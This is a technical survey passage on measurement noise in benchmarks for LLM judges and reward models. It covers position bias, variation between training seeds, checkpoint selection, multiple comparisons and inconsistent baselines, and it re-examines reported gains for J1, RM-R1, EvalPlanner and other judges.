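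Feng and colleagues measured contradictions between the two orders on 1,120 pairs of answers and found rates of 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama's rate is too high for noise alone, so it must have a position bias. Noise could in principle produce the other two rates, but it is unlikely to explain them, because in the same paper's repeated-run test a judge gave its usual verdict at least 97% of the time. At that level of consistency, two runs in the same order would disagree on at most about 6% of pairs.

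Comparing $q_1$ and $q_2$ gives more direct evidence. With noise alone, a judge should get about as many items right only when the better response comes first ($q_1$) as only when it comes second ($q_2$). In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), a 70B judge scores 85.5 on RewardBench when the better response always comes first and 91.1 when it always comes second. The 5.6-point gap equals $q_2 - q_1$ and shows a clear bias towards the second position. A paper that happened to use the favourable order would report 2.8 points more than the average of both orders, with no improvement in the judge.

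### How shuffling turns bias into variance

A fixed order shifts the score by half the difference between $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the shift is the same in every run. Drawing a random order for each item removes the shift on average, but adds an element of luck. Each of the $qn$ order-dependent items has a 50% chance of appearing in the order that the judge gets right. The number of correct results on one such item has a variance of 1/4, so the total has a variance of $qn/4$. Dividing by $n$ to get a score gives a standard deviation of

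$$SD_{\text{shuffle}} = \frac{\sqrt{qn/4}}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{4n}}$$

For J1-Llama-8B, with $q$ at 30.5% and 350 pairs, this standard deviation is 1.5 points. JudgeBench avoids this noise by running both orders, but a score based on one random order per pair would include it. On a benchmark with 3,000 items and a $q$ of 10%, the standard deviation is only 0.3 points.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* provides a check on the formula. With five random orders, the judge scored 88.9, 88.4, 88.6, 88.7 and 88.3 on RewardBench, a standard deviation of 0.24 points. The paper doesn't report $q$, but it must be at least 5.6%, the gap between the two fixed orders. With $q$ at that minimum, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points, or 0.25 after allowing for RewardBench's unequal sections. It's unclear why the five scores average 88.6, slightly above the 88.3 expected from the two fixed orders.

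The PPE results also fit. When two orders are exact opposites, every order-dependent item is correct in one and wrong in the other, so the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q/n}$. For untrained Llama this is 0.6 points, the same as the observed gap.

The ordinary standard error already includes shuffle noise, just as it includes decoding noise. But reruns won't reveal shuffle noise if the evaluation software always uses the same random seed for the order, because each rerun then shows the responses in the same order.

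When a paper compares two judges, the effect of response order on the gap between their scores depends on whether both judges get the same order for each pair. Suppose both have a $q$ of 30.5% on 350 pairs. With separate shuffles, the gap has a standard deviation of 2.1 points from the order alone. With a shared shuffle, this falls to zero if order affects both judges on the same pairs and they favor the same position on each. If they favor opposite positions on those pairs, as Llama and EvalPlanner seem to do, it rises to 3.0 points.

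*Self-Taught Evaluators* recommends averaging the scores from both orders, which removes shuffle noise completely but requires twice as many judgments. For J1-Llama-8B on JudgeBench, averaging would reduce the standard error of the score from 2.6 to 2.2 points.

If a ranking method ignores position, shuffling can also make a biased judge look less able to tell good responses from bad ones. *OSCAR* (2026), which ranks models from judges' verdicts, therefore includes each judge's position bias. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model but adds 1 to the score of whichever response comes first. When two responses are nearly equal, a small difference in quality changes each one's chance of winning, averaged over the two orders, about 21% less than it would without the bias.

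### J1's remedies

Whitehouse and colleagues tried three ways to make J1 less sensitive to order. They trained it on both orders of every pair instead of one random order, they used a consistency reward that requires the verdicts in both orders to be right, and they trained a pointwise judge, whose verdict can't flip when the order changes, though it can be a tie. The table shows flips for pairwise judges and ties for pointwise ones. A tie counts as half correct in the average PPE score.

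| J1 judge | JudgeBench, flips or ties | PPE, flips or ties | PPE, average of both orders | PPE, right in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, one random order | 32.9% | 36.7% | 58.0 | 38.3 |
| 8B, both orders | 27.7% | 36.8% | 58.8 | 39.1 |
| 8B, consistency reward | 26.0% | 28.7% | 58.3 | 43.9 |
| 70B, both orders | 20.6% | 21.9% | 72.6 | 61.2 |
| 8B, pointwise | 8.0% | 9.4% | 58.5 | 53.8 |
| 70B, pointwise | 16.6% | 13.7% | 71.9 | 65.0 |

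Training on both orders reduced flips on JudgeBench by about 18 pairs but had no effect on PPE. Since PPE has 36 times as many pairs, the improvement on JudgeBench may be due to chance. The consistency reward worked better, cutting flips on PPE by eight points.

The consistency reward can also look like a clear success or a slight failure, depending on which accuracy figure a paper reports. On PPE, it raised position-consistent accuracy by 4.8 points but lowered the average accuracy across both orders by 0.5 points. The judge became more consistent but no more accurate in a typical single judgment.

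Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that pointwise J1 outperforms pairwise J1 on position-consistent accuracy. On PPE, the 8B pointwise judge leads the 8B pairwise judge trained on both orders by 14.7 points. But the lead disappears if ties and verdicts that change with the order each count as half a point, with the pointwise judge scoring 58.5 and the pairwise judge 58.8. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge leads by 4.4 points at 8B and trails by 2.4 at 70B, and neither gap is large for 350 pairs.

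*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) found pointwise scoring clearly worse than pairwise judging. Its benchmark has 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments, each made up of a proposal describing an experiment from a published paper and a copy with a methodological flaw added. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, pointwise scoring was 4 to 19 points less accurate than pairwise judging averaged over both orders, even with three ratings per proposal and half credit for ties. The task favours side-by-side reading because the typical edit changes only 2% of the text. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the strongest position bias, lost the least accuracy when switched to pointwise scoring.

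### Are reasoning judges less sensitive to order?

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. It tested the 4B model for position bias on 1,000 RewardBench items, and the table shows how often the model gave the same verdict in both orders.

| RewardBench section | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
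| Chat | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Chat Hard | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Reasoning | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Average | 83.4% | 91.3% |

Some of this improvement follows from higher accuracy. An item that a judge gets right in only one order counts as half an error in the average of both orders, so $q$ can't exceed twice the error rate. With reasoning, the model's accuracy on the Reasoning section rose from 77% to 96%, so it can contradict itself on at most 8% of items. The judges also generated their text by sampling, so some contradictions are decoding noise.

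Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning led to more extreme reversals when the responses were swapped. On RewardBench and MT-Bench, they expressed the judge's verdict as a number and measured how far it moved when the order changed. Leaving out the reasoning always reduced the average squared movement, which gives large movements more weight, even in cases where it increased the average movement. This fits their finding that a judge is much more certain of its verdict after writing an analysis. Without reasoning, a swap might move the probability that response A is better from 60% to 40%, while a judge that reasons may go from near certainty in one response to near certainty in the other.

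*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also suggests that reasoning does not always reduce position bias. When four small models reasoned before making economic choices, the estimated position bias grew in three of them and reversed direction in the fourth. This is only indirect evidence about reward benchmarks, because the models were not judging responses and their choices also generally became more deterministic with reasoning.

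The verdicts of stronger reasoning models still depend on the order when the pairs are hard. Ebadian and colleagues tested frontier models with reasoning turned on. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were each right in exactly one order on 14% of the pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 on 23% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 47%. Opus 4.6 therefore scored about 66% averaged over both orders but only 43% when both verdicts had to be right. More reasoning effort raised accuracy in both orders for every model tested, with diminishing returns.

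These shares are probably higher than on an ordinary benchmark. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models had solved in both orders, which left a larger share of pairs where order matters. They also estimate from human reviews that about 14% of the remaining pairs are invalid, often because the edit doesn't clearly make the experiment worse, and a judge may reasonably be undecided on those.

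### What a verdict that is right in one order is worth

Averaging accuracy over both orders gives half credit for an item that a judge gets right in only one order, while position-consistent accuracy gives none. Which measure is fairer depends partly on whether the correct verdict was a lucky guess. Ebadian and colleagues took 8,781 cases in which a model was right in exactly one order and had Claude Opus 4.7 compare the model's reasoning with a description of the planted flaw. In 85.5% of cases, the reasoning identified the flaw and correctly explained why it mattered.

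This suggests that most of these verdicts reflect some real ability. But the two proposals are nearly identical, so an explanation for preferring the original can cover little except the edit. In the other order, the same model also produced arguments for the flawed version, sometimes listing as a strength the change it had listed as a flaw. If a developer plans to train on single verdicts in random order, the average accuracy across both orders shows how often that training signal will be right. Position-consistent accuracy is more informative if the judge must be dependable on each pair.

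The scoring of inconsistent pairs also affects comparisons between scalar and generative models. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues report 62.3 for Skywork's 8B scalar reward model and 53.4 for its 8B generative judge. The generative judge never declared a tie, and its verdict changed when the order was swapped on 18.9% of pairs, so its average over both orders was 62.9. The scalar model's nine-point lead therefore comes entirely from the generative judge's inconsistency between orders.

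## Retraining experiments: training seeds, checkpoint choice and ablation tables

Rerunning a trained judge shows how much that judge's score varies. A paper on a training method claims more broadly that the method tends to produce better judges than the alternative, and testing this requires training again with a different seed.

### What a single training run leaves out

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Suppose an old and a new method each produce one checkpoint, and a paired test finds the new checkpoint significantly better. This is evidence that the new checkpoint would also do better on fresh items. It isn't evidence that the new method would win again if both models were retrained, because evaluating the same two checkpoints doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

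If researchers instead train $K$ judges with each method and test them all on the same $n$ items, the variance of the average gain is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gain}) \approx \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{K} + \frac{V}{n}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of each method's score between training runs, and $V$ is the variance across items of the difference between the two methods' average results. A larger benchmark shrinks the second term but may barely reduce the first, because a lucky training run can make a judge better on many items at once. With only one run per method, researchers can't estimate $s_A$ or $s_B$.

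Random data order and starting values affect any training run. Reinforcement learning also depends on randomly sampled rollouts, which are the judge's own attempts during training. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled five rollouts per prompt at temperature 1. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout's reward with the group average, so a prompt gives no learning signal when all five verdicts are right or all are wrong. If the judge has an 80% chance of a correct verdict, this happens about a third of the time ($0.8^5 + 0.2^5 = 0.33$). For other prompts, the sampled rollouts determine which lines of reasoning training reinforces.

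### Reward models trained more than once

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on extra response pairs in which a language model had improved or worsened one relevant quality, such as factuality. They compared this method, Crome, with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the base model, they trained each version three times. The table shows the mean RewardBench score and standard deviation across the three runs for Bradley–Terry models and for pairwise models that output a preference directly, neither of which writes out reasoning.

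| Method | Pairwise | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.22 ± 0.56 | 79.14 ± 0.68 |
| RRM | 82.54 ± 0.12 | 83.46 ± 0.26 |
| Crome | 87.84 ± 0.09 | 85.46 ± 0.27 |

Crome's leads over RRM, 5.3 and 2.0 points, are much larger than the training noise. For the smaller lead, the variation between runs implies a standard error of 0.2 points. The choice of test items adds more uncertainty, with a standard error of about 0.7 points by Wang's rule. Srivastava and colleagues call their gains statistically significant because they exceed several standard deviations, but those standard deviations measure only the variation between training runs. The 2.0-point lead remains significant when both sources are counted, at about 2.7 standard errors.

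Section scores varied more than the overall average. The standard Bradley–Terry model's Safety score had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so a single training run could easily have shown a misleading gain or loss.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one, so Crome's 0.09 may be low by chance. Pooling all six set-ups gives a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so two single runs of the same method would typically differ by about 0.6. Srivastava and colleagues trained their other base models only once. On one of these, Qwen2.5-7B, the pairwise version of Crome leads RRM by 1.1 points, only about twice that typical difference.

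Malik and colleagues trained about 120 scalar reward models for the RewardBench 2 paper but don't report standard deviations across seeds. Their tables include two pairs of models with the same base model, training data, learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the data). One pair scored 60.0 and 59.1 on RewardBench 2, and the other 72.9 and 71.9. If only the seed differs within each pair, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points. The same pairs differ by 0.1 and 0.3 points on the original RewardBench and by 0.4 and 1.1 on RM-Bench. This is weak evidence because the tables leave out some settings. For example, they don't identify which of the low-scoring models were trained on deliberately reversed labels.

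### Seed noise in reinforcement learning

Experiments on mathematics, code and search give some idea of how much reinforcement learning results vary between seeds. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) is the closest to J1 in method because it retrained a model with GRPO. Its three seeds averaged 50.22, 50.16 and 49.50 across six mathematics benchmarks. Three runs of VC-PPO, another algorithm, averaged 50.85. A paper that compared one run of each algorithm could have reported a lead for VC-PPO of anywhere from 0.2 to 1.7 points.

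The table compares these results with other retraining experiments.

| Source | Task | Training | Runs per method | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | RewardBench, 9B models | Supervised | 3 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | Mathematics, average of six benchmarks | Reinforcement learning | 3 | 0.4 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Programming, 32B model | Reinforcement learning | 3 | below 0.5 |
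| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Programming, 7B model | Reinforcement learning | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *SD-Search* | Questions answered with search, 3B model | Reinforcement learning | 5 | 0.8 |
| *SD-Search* | The same questions, 3B model | Supervised | 5 | 0.7 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Reasoning in Greek | Supervised | 3 | 4.4 |

In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the larger model varied less between seeds. *SD-Search* (2026) attributes the slightly lower variation of its supervised method (0.7 versus 0.8) to supervised training in general, but such a small difference, with five runs each, can't show this.

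The last row is an outlier. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. When the scores didn't improve, they spent weeks building five more training datasets. Then they retrained one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 with greedy decoding. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of the data or training recipe they had measured.

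The weak run left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. A judge could fail in the same way, since a judgment with no readable verdict normally counts as an error. A standard deviation describes this pattern poorly, because most runs may score about the same while an occasional one does much worse. A baseline trained only once could be one of those worse runs.

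Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculate how many seeds a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\Delta$ at the 5% level, the number of training runs per method is about

$$K \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Confirming a one-point gain takes four runs per method if the standard deviation is 0.5 points, and ten if it is 0.8. These figures ignore item sampling error, and the formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small. Kirouane and Petrocheilos aimed for 90% power, which would have required about 11 runs per method to confirm their largest effect (6.3 points) and 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, but they lacked the resources for either.

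Judges trained by reinforcement learning may vary either more or less than these models. If their standard deviation on RewardBench is 0.8 points, the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A new method with no real advantage would then beat the baseline by at least one point in about one in five comparisons.

### Reasoning gains on small benchmarks

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether reported gains in mathematical reasoning survive a standard evaluation. They first ran nine released models 20 times each, with different decoding seeds, on AIME'24 (30 problems), AMC'23 (40) and MATH500 (500). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest variation on the two small sets. The 15-point figure is probably a range between runs, because independent results on 30 problems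 can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points.

They then evaluated a larger group of models with the same software and hardware, using ten seeds for the small benchmarks and three for the rest. The table shows some of the 1.5B models. The last three are versions of R1-Distill that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
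| R1-Distill | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME, AMC and a third benchmark, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. On AIME'24, for example, Open-RS2 leads R1-Distill by 2.6 points, with a standard error of 2.9 even after ten runs of each model. Of the models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks.

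Other gains held up. Reinforcement learning raised a 7B Qwen mathematics model from 64.3 to 79.4 on MATH500, and supervised training on reasoning examples also brought consistent improvements. The finding therefore applies to small gains over an already strong model, which papers on judges also usually report.

The large swings don't carry over to reward benchmarks, which have many more items. If noise shrinks with the square root of the number of items, R1-Distill's 4.8 points on 30 problems correspond to about 1.4 points on JudgeBench's 350 pairs and 0.5 on a benchmark the size of RewardBench. The JudgeBench figure is close to the estimates from repeated judging. JudgeBench's coding subset has only 42 pairs, about as few items as AMC'23, so gains on it are just as doubtful.

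Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested other evaluation settings, such as temperature, hardware and prompt format, but they didn't retrain any models. Each method has a single released checkpoint, so even DeepScaleR's gain shows only that this checkpoint is better, and a second training run might do worse. For judges, the study supports repeated evaluation with identical software and settings.

### J1's ablation tables

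An ablation table compares versions of a method that each differ in one part. Whitehouse and colleagues give several for the 8B pairwise J1 judge, with one result per version. Together they contain eight different judges, all trained from the same base model:

| Change from the default | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Negative reward for wrong verdicts | 85.4 | 70.8 | 44.9 |
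| Extra reward for correct format | 85.6 | 71.8 | 40.3 |
| Prompt asks for a plan first | 85.8 | 71.8 | 44.3 |
| Scores instead of a verdict | 85.8 | 72.3 | 41.7 |
| Scores and a verdict | 85.1 | 71.5 | 41.4 |
| No KL penalty | 84.9 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| Entropy bonus | 84.1 | 71.7 | 39.4 |

The KL penalty keeps the judge close to the model it started from, and the entropy bonus encourages more varied output.

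Each difference combines the effect of the change with random variation between training runs, and one run per version isn't enough to separate them. We can still estimate how much the scores of eight equally good judges would vary. By Wang's rule, two judges with accuracy $p$ disagree on about $p(1-p)$ of the $n$ items, so their scores should vary around a common value with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(2n)}$. The next table applies this to three of the benchmarks, with the usual adjustments for section averages and for RM-Bench's repeated prompts.

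| Benchmark | Range of the eight scores | Actual standard deviation | Expected if all eight are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.1 to 85.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| RM-Bench | 69.8 to 73.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| JudgeBench | 39.4 to 44.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The actual spread is barely larger than the expected one. The judge with the negative reward beats the default by 2.9 points on JudgeBench, but trails it by 2.6 points on RM-Bench. Chance alone could explain the JudgeBench gain. If the eight judges disagree less than Wang's rule predicts, as versions of one model might, more of the spread reflects real differences in accuracy, though these could still come from the training seeds.

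On RM-Bench, the default beats all seven alternatives, by an average of 2.0 points. Either all seven changes lower the score, or the default run did unusually well on this benchmark. The second explanation is plausible, because one of the eight had to score highest and a default score that is high by chance makes every alternative look worse.

The entropy bonus has more evidence against it, since the judge trained with it scores below the default on all six benchmarks that Whitehouse and colleagues used. But all six scores come from one checkpoint. A poor training run could have lowered them all, so testing on more benchmarks can't replace training with more seeds.

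Position bias also differed between versions. On JudgeBench, the default judge scored 11.7 points higher with the pairs in their original order than in the swapped order. The judge trained on one random order per pair scored 11.1 points higher in the swapped order, and the judge with the consistency reward scored 12.3 points higher in that order. The training changes may have caused these reversals, but the direction of the bias could also depend on the seed. If it does, retraining the judge with a different seed could change its score in a single fixed order by ten points or more.

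Whitehouse and colleagues draw fairly modest conclusions from these tables. They describe J1 as robust to the choice of prompt and the effects of the extra rewards as marginal. Both descriptions fit the numbers. They also conclude that encouraging more exploration generally lowers performance. That conclusion rests on one run without the KL penalty and one with the entropy bonus, and the run without the penalty scored slightly above the default on JudgeBench.

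### Choosing the best checkpoint

A training run produces many checkpoints, and developers usually try several settings. Whitehouse and colleagues chose their models by overall accuracy on RewardBench, which is also one of the benchmarks they report. They tried four values for the strength of the KL penalty and chose one by accuracy on a development set.

The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if every score is unbiased. If $k$ checkpoints are equally good and their scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the best score exceeds the true accuracy by the following amount on average:

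| Checkpoints compared | Average excess | On RewardBench, if $s$ = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 $s$ | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 $s$ | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 $s$ | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 $s$ | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 $s$ | 1.3 points |

Choosing the best of ten checkpoints could therefore account for most of a one-point gain on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, where the standard deviation is 1.9 points, it would add 2.9 points. These estimates assume independent checkpoints, but neighbouring checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the actual increase is smaller.

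Checkpoints usually differ somewhat in true accuracy, so choosing the highest-scoring one tends to select a better one. Suppose the true accuracies of ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the noise in their scores has the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring checkpoint is then expected to score 1.1 points above the average. About half of this gain is real, so the judge that developers release is better than a typical checkpoint. But if the baseline had only one attempt, the whole 1.1 points is an unfair advantage when comparing the methods.

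Selecting a model by its RewardBench score inflates that score more than its scores on other benchmarks. J1's JudgeBench and RM-Bench scores are less affected because they weren't used to choose the model. Choosing among the eight recipes can't have raised J1's RewardBench score much, since two alternatives scored 0.1 points higher than the default recipe.

For each combination of base model and training data, Malik and colleagues report the best model "across hyperparameters and seeds". They ran most of their early searches on one base model, Tulu 8B SFT, so it had more chances at a high score than the others. This makes small differences between base models in their table of results hard to interpret.

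Variation between checkpoints can also help researchers choose a benchmark. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, summarise a study by Heineman and colleagues that compares this noise with how well a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio led to more reliable decisions in small experiments.

### Many benchmarks and many variants

The more comparisons a paper makes, the more likely it is that at least one looks significant by chance. With a 5% false alarm rate and $m$ independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^m$. This is 26% for one new judge on six benchmarks. Comparing J1's seven alternatives with the default on six benchmarks makes 42 comparisons, which would give a probability of 88% and about two expected false alarms. J1's comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve the same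 default run, so false alarms tend to occur together, but the expected number stays the same.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 42 comparisons, a difference must reach 3.24 standard errors instead of 1.96. On JudgeBench, this raises the smallest significant gap between two of these judges from about 5.2 points to 8.6.

Under Wang's rule, about six of the 42 differences in J1's tables would pass an uncorrected test, compared with the two expected by chance, which suggests that some of the judges really do differ. Only the 3.6-point drop on RM-Bench without the KL penalty could survive the correction, and only if the nine comparisons on each prompt are not too strongly correlated. Even then, the test would show only that the two checkpoints differ, and further training runs would be needed to show that removing the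 penalty caused the drop.

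## Published results checked: which reported gains exceed the noise

The tables in papers on judges contain enough information to estimate which gains could be noise, even without counts of discordant items. They also show differences in prompts, scoring and averaging, some of which change scores more than noise does.

### What the papers report

The table below covers a chosen sample of papers, so it can't show how common each practice is. J1 and RM-R1 date from 2025. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains F/S-RM, which gives an immediate verdict when it is confident and otherwise reasons first. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Eval-Skill, which leaves the judge's weights unchanged and adds a written guide, called a skill, to its prompt. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Gnani-Evon,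 a language model for English and eight Indian languages, and a 26-billion-parameter judge built for further training. The table also includes AdaJudge, the scalar reward model by Miao and colleagues, for comparison.

The last row lists three other generative judges. "Not checked" is no evidence that a paper leaves the information out.

| Judge | Decoding | Runs; error bars in main results | Response order | Test items | Baselines |
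|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Greedy | 1; none | One random order; both orders on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval | Full sets; GPT-4o pairs of JudgeBench | Some rerun, some copied |
| RM-R1 | Not checked | Not checked; none | Not checked | Full sets | Rerun where the model was open, otherwise copied |
| F/S-RM | Temperature 0.6 | 8 samples; none | Both orders, averaged | Full RewardBench; GPT-4o pairs of JudgeBench; three comparisons per RM-Bench prompt | J1 and RM-R1 scores match the original papers |
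| Eval-Skill | Temperature 0.7 | 3, except on RM-Bench; none | Shuffled | Full sets minus 50 to 100 items per domain; no Ties | Rerun with one common prompt |
| Gnani-Evon judge | Not checked | Not checked; none | Not checked | RM-Bench; reduced subset of JudgeBench | Not checked |
| AdaJudge | None (scalar) | Not checked; none | None (scores each response alone) | RM-Bench; GPT-4o pairs of JudgeBench | Retrained on the same base models |
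| Reward Reasoning Model, DeepSeek-GRM, Think-RM | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The order entry for F/S-RM follows from its published counts. Wu and colleagues compare its two modes on 5,970 RewardBench verdicts and 700 JudgeBench verdicts, exactly twice the number of pairs in each benchmark. The accuracies implied by these counts are close to the reported scores.

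### Baselines that don't match

Yue and colleagues gave every baseline the same prompt. The 7B RM-R1 judge built on Qwen-Instruct scored 76.8 on RewardBench in their test, but 85.2 in its own paper. Their test set was slightly smaller because they held out 100 items per section, but 8.4 points is far too large a gap to come from that or from noise. The likely cause is the prompt. *RM-R1* trained this judge with long instructions to classify the task, then write a rubric or solve the problem before judging. Another 7B version, trained with a short prompt, lost only 2.6 points in the same test (80.1 to 77.5). A new method could therefore appear to gain eight points only because the baseline ran with an unfamiliar prompt.

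Copying a baseline's score avoids this problem but can mix scoring rules. Wu and colleagues list JudgeBench scores of 73.0 for their 8B hybrid judge and 60.0 for J1-Llama-70B. The 60.0 is position-consistent accuracy, while the 73.0 appears to be an average over both response orders. J1-Llama-70B scores 70.8 by that measure, which cuts the lead from 13.0 points to 2.2, or about one standard error.

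Some copied numbers may come from the wrong benchmark. The same table lists a JudgeBench score of 56.5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Tan and colleagues measured 47.1. *RM-R1* reports 56.5 as the model's score on RMB, a different benchmark with 25,845 test cases on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table's JudgeBench score for DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 69.0, also equals that model's RMB score.

Published baselines disagree even on the same benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Whitehouse and colleagues report 92.7 on RewardBench's Chat section and 64.4 on Safety, while *RM-R1* reports 85.5 and 75.6. The overall scores are much closer, at 69.5 and 70.4. For GPT-4o, the two papers report the same two scores for Safety and Reasoning, but swapped.

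How a paper averages its scores can also create a gain. Raj and colleagues report 90.8 on RM-Bench for their judge and 87.3 for a judge with 235 billion parameters. They base a headline claim on this 3.5-point lead, that their judge beats a model nine times its size. The table shows the underlying scores.

| RM-Bench | 26B judge | 235B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, Math, Code, Safety | 76.1, 93.9, 84.4, 95.7 | 76.5, 96.9, 81.4, 94.4 |
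| Average of the four domains | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| Easy, Normal, Hard | 94.1, 92.0, 86.4 | 94.0, 90.5, 77.4 |
| Average of the three difficulty levels | 90.8 | 87.3 |

The two averages should agree if both weight every domain equally, as the official score does. They agree for the larger judge but differ by 3.3 points for the smaller one. The smaller judge's difficulty scores probably use other weights, such as counting every prompt equally, which would reduce the effect of its weak Chat results. With equal domain weights, its lead is only 0.2 points.

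Yue and colleagues list a score of 89.89 for one judge on Precise Instruction Following, but this is an error, because three runs on 60 items can't produce that percentage. The average in the same row implies the score is about 58.9.

### J1 against EvalPlanner

J1 and EvalPlanner are more closely matched. Both 70B judges were trained on the same synthetic response pairs, J1 with online reinforcement learning and EvalPlanner with two rounds of direct preference optimization on judgments collected beforehand. Whitehouse and colleagues present the comparison as a direct test of online training.

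The table includes FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs that tests whether a judge can check several constraints at once. The standard errors use Wang's rule for the variance of a paired difference. The higher RM-Bench figure assumes that all nine comparisons on a prompt are perfectly correlated. The higher PPE Correctness figure assumes a design effect of 3.5, which Miller's results on MGSM imply.

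| Benchmark | EvalPlanner-70B | J1-70B | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.8 | 93.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| RM-Bench | 82.1 | 82.7 | +0.6 | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| JudgeBench | 56.6 | 60.0 | +3.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| FollowBenchEval | 65.4 | 69.3 | +3.9 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| PPE Preference | 65.6 | 66.3 | +0.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| PPE Correctness | 70.2 | 72.9 | +2.7 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 3.6 to 6.7 |

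According to the paper's abstract, J1 outperforms all existing judges of its size, but it scores slightly below EvalPlanner on RewardBench. Both that difference and J1's lead on RM-Bench are within the noise.

The JudgeBench lead is 12 pairs (210 against 198). By the large-sample version of McNemar's test, this is significant at the 5% level only if there are at most 37 pairs that one judge gets right and the other gets wrong. The exact version lowers the limit to 30. Wang's rule predicts about 85 such pairs, which would be too many for the lead to be significant under either version.

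J1 and EvalPlanner share a base model and training data, but the evidence suggests that they differ on more than 37 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs (11%). Based on tests by Norman and colleagues, two runs of the same judge at temperature zero would give different verdicts on roughly 10% of the pairs, or 35 of 350, even with each pair judged in only one order. The immediate and reasoning modes of F/S-RM, which share the same weights, differ in correctness on 307 of 700 verdicts (44%). J1 and EvalPlanner both reason before judging, so they probably disagree less than those two modes, but 11% would still be very low.

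On FollowBenchEval, J1 leads by eight pairs, or nearly four points. This lead is significant only if the judges disagree on 16 pairs or fewer, but Wang's rule predicts about 45 disagreements. The lead is therefore weaker evidence than a 2.7-point gap on PPE Correctness.

The PPE Correctness gain is the convincing one. The benchmark has 12,700 pairs, so the gain is nearly five standard errors even in an unpaired analysis. Several pairs can share a prompt, but this clustering would have to increase the variance almost sixfold to make the unpaired result non-significant. J1 leads on all five parts of the benchmark, by 4.3 points in mathematics, 3.8 in code, 3.0 in instruction following, 1.5 on graduate-level science questions and 0.6 on general knowledge.

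The same recipe has much clearer results at 8B. J1 leads EvalPlanner by 41 pairs on JudgeBench, which would be significant even if the two judges differed on all 350 pairs. It also leads by 5.3 points on RM-Bench and 6.4 on PPE Correctness. Its 2.7-point lead on RewardBench is about 3.5 standard errors, though J1 is 7.4 points ahead on Chat and 3.7 behind on Chat Hard. The evidence that J1's training beats EvalPlanner's is therefore strong for the small model and modest for the large one, though both comparisons use only one training run per judge.

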